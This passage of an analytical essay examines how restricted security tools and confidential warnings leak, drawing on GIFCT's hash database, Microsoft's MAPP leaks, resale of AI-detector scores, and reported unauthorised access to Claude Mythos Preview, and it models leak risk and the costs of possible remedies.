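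GIFCT faces a different obstacle, which is that nobody can check a hash's label once the original video is gone. A platform may have to delete the video after a certain time to comply with privacy law, but the hash can stay in the database. GIFCT lets members remove hashes for this reason but doesn't require it. If 1% of its 2.4 million hashes were mislabeled, that would be 24,000 errors.

### Content cartels

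In 2020 the legal scholar evelyn douek called such arrangements "content cartels". The objection concerns the companies' power as well as their mistakes. When a few large companies agree on what to remove, smaller platforms that had no part in the decision end up following it, and users who disagree have fewer places to go. Outsiders can't inspect the database, so they can't tell which company was responsible for a removal. Cooperation can also make a disputed decision look like a consensus. Still, douek accepted that platforms sometimes need to cooperate, and mainly wanted outside oversight when they do.

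GIFCT's main answer is that adding a hash doesn't remove anything from other members' platforms, because each member applies its own rules. This is reasonable for YouTube, which has plenty of staff to make its own judgments, but much weaker for a small platform that trusts every label.

GIFCT also says it restricts the database to severe content on which members broadly agree, but the range has grown. At first the database covered only images and videos from organisations on a United Nations sanctions list. In 2019 GIFCT added footage that attackers made of their own violence, and after a review in 2021 it added manifestos and branded propaganda.

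Most hashes now have a label for the kind of behaviour. About 76% of those labels are for glorifying terrorist acts, and only 2% for credible threats of an imminent attack. People may disagree about whether a song or speech glorifies a murder, though they can usually agree on whether a video shows one. The objection is therefore stronger against this part of GIFCT's database than against the IWF's list of child abuse images, which are illegal in most countries.

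The range of information that members share may grow further. GIFCT's *Investigators Community of Practice Outputs Support Member T&S Efforts* describes a new confidentiality agreement that will prepare the way for this. Lantern's experience with account details suggests that sharing more kinds of information would help investigators, but that mistakes would do more harm to individuals.

Some reforms have reduced the largest companies' control. BSR's 2021 assessment made 47 recommendations, and by the end of 2022 GIFCT had taken over management of the database from Meta. It had also begun checking every year whether members still met its conditions. Its board consisted of Meta, Microsoft and YouTube until members elected Discord and Twitch to join them for 2026. The original three will still have a majority if they keep their seats.

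Other recommendations had less effect. BSR wanted GIFCT to publish summaries of its board and advisory committee minutes. GIFCT reported in 2022 that it was sharing the minutes among the board, the staff and the committee, which doesn't help the public. It also put off deciding how to measure members' use of the database. Without such a measure, outsiders can't tell whether members make independent decisions or remove nearly everything that matches.

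There are good reasons not to publish everything. BSR warned in its assessment of Lantern that more openness could help offenders manipulate the system, discourage companies from joining for fear of lawsuits, and attract governments that want users' data. It suggested sharing more with a small group of outsiders than with the general public. An auditor could check a random sample of entries in confidence and publish the error rate, much as an auditor can test a secret detector. This would require members to keep the original files for the sample, at least where the law allows it.

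The developers' exchange about copied models deserves especially close outside scrutiny because AI developers benefit directly from shutting out a company that is building a cheaper rival. GIFCT's members, by comparison, have little to gain commercially from removing a terrorist video. If the signs of copying that developers share are too broad, they could also exclude a university or start-up that only uses a model heavily. An independent reviewer could check whether each warning concerned a real breach of the rules or only an unwelcome competitor.

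Users need a way to correct mistakes too. GIFCT already requires each member to hear appeals, but a successful appeal on one platform doesn't restore the same post on the others. Participants in the Global Network Initiative's discussion wanted people to be able to challenge wrongful removals and have the databases corrected. When a platform reverses a decision, it could send a correction through the same system that carried the warning, so that every member that acted on the warning could review its own decision. Several participants worried about government pressure and censorship, but one thought that refusing to share hashes and signals would probably put human rights at greater risk, especially those of children.

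## How do restricted tools and confidential warnings leak?

A restricted tool or a confidential warning can reach the wrong people in four main ways. A member of the programme may pass it on, deliberately or through carelessness. Somebody may steal or sell an account. A contractor may have access but weaker security than the company that hired it. A law may require a member to disclose the tool or warning to its government. A remedy for one of these can be useless against another. The threat of expulsion, for example, may make a careless member more careful, but it won't release a company from its country's laws.

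### Microsoft's early warnings

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives security companies early details of flaws in Microsoft's software so they can build detectors for attacks that use them. Microsoft started it in 2008 because attackers were taking apart its monthly patches to find the flaws they fixed. Security companies had to take apart the same patches, so they released their detection hours or days after the patches came out (Van Horenbeeck, 2012, *Inside the MAPP program*). With MAPP, detection is usually ready when the patch comes out.

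Members receive a technical description of each flaw, instructions for recognising a file or network message that exploits it, and often a harmless sample file that triggers it, for testing their detectors. Much of this would also help someone writing an attack. Van Horenbeeck, who managed the programme, acknowledged the risk and listed two main protections: a non-disclosure agreement and sending the details no earlier than members needed them.

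In March 2012, Microsoft patched a flaw in the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. Two days later it learned of public code that could crash unpatched machines. Microsoft (2012) said details in the code appeared to match those it had given MAPP members. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, suspected that either a member or someone inside Microsoft had leaked them, according to a news story on Vulners.

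That May, Wee (2012) announced in *MAPP Update* that Microsoft had removed a member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaching its non-disclosure agreement. This is the only case in which Microsoft has publicly established that a particular MAPP member was at fault. Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak* reported that Microsoft wouldn't explain how it had traced the leak or exactly what DPTech had done. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether DPTech had published the code, given it to someone else or failed to protect it.

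MAPP came under suspicion again in 2021, after attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software before the patches came out. Microsoft investigated whether a member had leaked the details but, unlike in 2012, didn't announce an expulsion. The journalist behind the newsletter Security Conversations recalls arguing with a Microsoft manager about leaks before patches as early as 2008, when the company presented MAPP.

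### The SharePoint attacks

The 2025 case did far more damage, but the evidence of a leak is circumstantial. In May, a researcher demonstrated a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation, at a hacking contest in Berlin. Microsoft sent MAPP members notices about it on June 24, July 3 and July 7, and the first attacks came on July 7, a day before the patch was due. Attackers compromised more than 400 organisations, including the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons, according to Red Hot Cyber (2025).

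Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys reports of software flaws, thought the timing pointed to MAPP. "A leak happened here somewhere," he told The Register, as quoted by Slashdot. Microsoft investigated whether a leak had helped two Chinese state-linked groups it had seen exploiting the flaw, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*.

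The timing is evidence of a leak, but weaker evidence than it looks. About eight weeks passed between the contest and the patch, and MAPP members had the details for the last two. If attackers who knew nothing of the notices were equally likely to start attacking on any day in that period, they had about a one-in-four chance of starting in those two weeks. The timing therefore multiplies the odds of a leak by about four. Someone who initially thought a leak from MAPP was 20% likely should now think it about 50% likely, which justifies an investigation but not an accusation. The details could also have leaked from Microsoft or from the contest, which Childs's organisation runs.

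Microsoft did not publicly name a culprit, but on August 20 it announced that it would limit Chinese companies' access to MAPP, according to FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025). A spokesperson said the limits covered companies in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", including China. These companies would no longer receive sample attack code, and would get a general written description at the same time as the patch.

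Microsoft has since put members into four tiers:

| Tier | Notice before the patch | Who belongs to it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Members that a law or policy obliges to report flaws, and beginners |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Members with no such obligation |
| ANS | 5 days | Experienced members that share data on threats |
| Validate | Not published | Invited members that help test Microsoft's guidance |

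Applicants must declare any obligation to report flaws to third parties. Those with such an obligation stay in the lowest tier and get no sample code, however well they behave.

Short notice is a sensible response to laws that require companies to report flaws to their government. If a company has two days to report a flaw and Microsoft sends it the details six hours before the patch, the patch will already be public when the report is due. The company can then obey the law and keep its agreement with Microsoft. Short notice works less well if officials can demand the information at once, or if attackers can use it within a few hours.

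The rule also spares Microsoft from proving who leaked. But it judges a company's risk by its location, so a Chinese firm gets less warning than firms elsewhere, however careful it is. The rule may also target the wrong cause, since nobody has shown that a reporting law contributed to the SharePoint attacks.

### Detection scores for a few dollars

Students can buy results from AI-text detectors that the makers supply only to institutions. *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy* (Moorhouse and Jia, 2026) describes sellers on popular shopping sites who, for a few dollars, will run a student's essay through the same detector that the student's university uses. The sellers offer single reports, bulk purchases and monthly subscriptions, and many raise their prices when final essays are due.

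Moorhouse and Jia, who teach at the City University of Hong Kong, say it is unclear how the sellers get access. They could be using stolen accounts, or staff could be selling their own. The size of the market is also unknown. Moorhouse and Jia's impression that the practice is becoming common is based on the number of sellers and on conversations with students and colleagues, which is good evidence that the market exists but says little about its size.

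Some students submit the same essay several times and edit it until the score looks safe. This is the retrying that makes open queries so exposing, at a price. If c is the price of a report and each new version has a chance m of passing, independently of the others, then

average cost of passing = c / m

At $3 a report, a student whose rewrites pass one time in ten would pay $30 on average to get one that passes. That might deter someone who produces thousands of fake reviews, but it is unlikely to deter a student who could fail a course.

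Many of the buyers may not have cheated. Students know that detectors wrongly flag genuine work, particularly by people writing in a second language, and they can't check their own essays in advance. A university could let each student see the score for one draft. This would take honest customers away from the sellers, though it would also give each cheat one free test against the detector. It would be safer for students too, because some buyers complained that the seller's check had stored their essay, which led to a plagiarism accusation when they submitted it.

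Moorhouse and Jia want the detectors' makers to investigate the sellers and cut them off. The makers could look for accounts that check essays from many universities, or whose traffic follows the sellers' prices rather than the institution's deadlines. They also have to protect their own systems, because vetting customers doesn't prevent intrusions into them. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI-writing detection to universities, found that someone had unauthorised access to some of its systems from October 1 to November 23, 2026. According to *Letter from Turnitin CEO Chris Caren to customers on 30 November 2026* (Caren, 2026), the intruder may have obtained some users' names and email addresses, but there was no indication that anyone had accessed student papers. The letter reports no theft of a detector.

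### Outsiders in Claude Mythos Preview

Two weeks after Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to its first partners, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of outsiders in a private online forum had been using it since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documentation. SiliconANGLE reported that the evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration, which makes it much stronger than an anonymous claim alone.

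*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one of the users worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly hadn't used the model for cyberattacks.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and said it had no indication that the activity had spread further. It doesn't appear to have published the outcome. If the report was right, the weak point was a supplier rather than the partners Anthropic had carefully chosen.

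David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. That is a good reason to expect leaks from a programme this large, although this particular leak seems to have come from somewhere else. Lindner also concluded that China must already have broken in, but the forum group's access is very weak evidence for that. A contractor's employee has an advantage that a foreign intelligence service may lack, even though the service has more resources.

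In March, Fortune (2026) found drafts describing the unreleased model in a data store that Anthropic itself had mistakenly left unsecured. This leak was much smaller, because it revealed that the model existed but didn't let anyone use it.

### How group size changes the risk

Lindner's point follows from the same arithmetic as for embargoes, with years in place of weeks. If each member has an independent 1% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak rises quickly with the size of the group:

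| Members | Chance of a leak within one year | Within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11% | 30% |
| 50 | 39% | 78% |
| 200 | 87% | 99.8% |

Project Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in two months, which on these assumptions would raise its yearly risk of a leak from 39% to 87%. For a group of 200 to have the same risk as a group of 12, each member's chance of leaking would have to fall from 1% to about 0.06%.

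MAPP gives a rough check on the 1% figure. It had 65 members in July 2010, according to Microsoft (2010), and one confirmed leak in roughly its first four years. If membership was about the same throughout, that is one leak in 260 member-years, or about 0.4% per member per year. With only one leak to go on, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 2%, and any leaks Microsoft never discovered would raise it.

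The calculation can also be misleading if it counts organisations rather than the people who might leak. Suppose 50 organisations each let 40 employees use a tool, and each employee has a 0.05% chance of leaking it in a year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 63%. The tool's owner could reduce this to 22% by asking each organisation to limit access to ten named users, which would be easier than expelling organisations.

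Some members are much more likely to leak than others. Suppose a group has 45 members that each have a 0.2% chance of leaking and five that each have an 8.2% chance, for an average of 1%. The chance of at least one leak is about 40%, almost the same as the 39% for a group of 50 in which every member has a 1% chance. Removing the five risky members cuts the first group's chance to 9%, whereas removing five members from the equal group cuts its chance only to 36%. Identifying the risky members is therefore useful, provided that the owner can do so without simply guessing from their size or nationality.

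Members' risks are also linked. Several may use the same contractor, login provider or security software, and one break-in there exposes them all. Suppose half of each member's 1% risk comes from a contractor that all 50 share. The chance of any leak in a year falls from 39% to about 23%, because many leaks now happen together. The average number of members exposed stays the same, so leaks are rarer but some expose far more members. Shrinking the group doesn't reduce the risk from the contractor. A reporting law also creates a shared risk, since it applies to every member in the country and expelling one leaves the others under the same duty.

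Each new member also adds less to the chance of a leak than the one before. A thirteenth member raises it by 0.9 percentage points, while adding one to a group of 200 raises it by about 0.1. Large groups still have reason to choose new members carefully, because a second leak can do further damage if it reaches a more dangerous adversary or reveals a newer version of the tool. But an owner with hundreds of members should treat a leak as nearly certain, and put more effort into noticing it and limiting the harm.

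### What the remedies cost

**Hosted access** probably limited the damage in the Mythos case, as the reports describe people using the model, not copying it. However, the group had reportedly been using it for two weeks when Bloomberg published its story. Hosting also did not stop the sale of AI-text scores, because sellers need only the detector's output. With hosted access, honest members must send sensitive files to someone else, and they lose the tool whenever the service is down.

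Staged timing works well for warnings that will soon become public anyway. In 2025, the first MAPP notice went out two weeks before the patch, according to SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*. If a leak is equally likely on each day of the notice period, cutting the period from 14 days to five lowers the risk by 64%, and cutting it to six hours by 98%.

Staged warnings disadvantage the members who get the shortest notice, and their customers. If a company needs 24 hours to build and test a detector but gets six hours' notice of a patch, its customers go without that protection for the first 18 hours after the release, while attackers are studying the patch. Staging suits deepfake detectors less well, because giving a newsroom the tool a month after everyone else would only delay the risk that the newsroom leaks it.

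Sending fewer details also makes a leak less harmful. MAPP members under reporting laws get no sample code, so an attacker who obtained their notices would have more work to do. But withholding details also makes defense harder. Van Horenbeeck wrote that without MAPP's data, companies often had to guess which values in a file would trigger a flaw, which made their detection less effective. An owner can avoid some of this by sending each company full details of only the flaws it needs to know about. A company that protects only email could get full details of the flaws that arrive by email and nothing about the rest, although it might then miss an attack that combined an email flaw with another kind.

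**Marked copies** differ slightly from one recipient to the next, so the owner can trace a leaked copy to its recipient. The owner can vary the wording of a warning or make tiny changes to a detector's weights. If a copy can take one of two forms at each of k places, there are 2^k possible copies, so six places are enough to tell 50 members apart and eight are enough for 200. In 2012, the public code pointed to MAPP as a whole because it matched what every member had received. A unique mark might have identified a single member immediately.

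A mark shows which copy leaked, but not who leaked it. If someone steals a newsroom's copy and leaks it, the mark points to the newsroom, so the owner should investigate before punishing anyone. Marks also can't trace a leaker who describes the secret in their own words. If the owner marks copies by changing the detector's weights, it has to test that every version makes the same mistakes at the same rate. Otherwise, one member may get a worse detector than another for reasons unrelated to its needs.

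Audits can catch poor security before it causes a leak, but only if they check how members protect what they receive. MAPP members must report 10 days after each monthly release on how useful the data was, and after 30 days on which flaws they built protection against. These reports identify companies that receive warnings without using them to protect anyone, which is a good reason to remove them. The reports don't cover how members store the warnings, so a member that leaked could still file excellent ones. A security inspection would check storage, and large companies could easily afford one, but small companies might not be able to. The owner could inspect only the members that hold copies of the tool, and could pay for the inspections of the smallest.

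**Expulsion** ends a member's access to future secrets but doesn't recover those it has already passed on. DPTech was expelled about two months after the code appeared. An owner that can suspend members during an investigation doesn't have to choose between leaving a likely leaker in place for months and risking the expulsion of an innocent company. Even a justified expulsion harms the member's customers, who did nothing wrong but lose their early protection.

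A policy of expelling every member that leaks would also encourage members to hide accidents. Suppose an owner can close a stolen login within a day if the member reports it at once, but otherwise takes 30 days to notice. If the policy makes half of the affected members stay silent, the average exposure rises from one day to 15.5 days. Members that promptly report an honest mistake should therefore keep their place, perhaps with a lower limit for a while. The owner can reserve expulsion for members that leaked deliberately, concealed a leak or repeatedly ignored the security rules.
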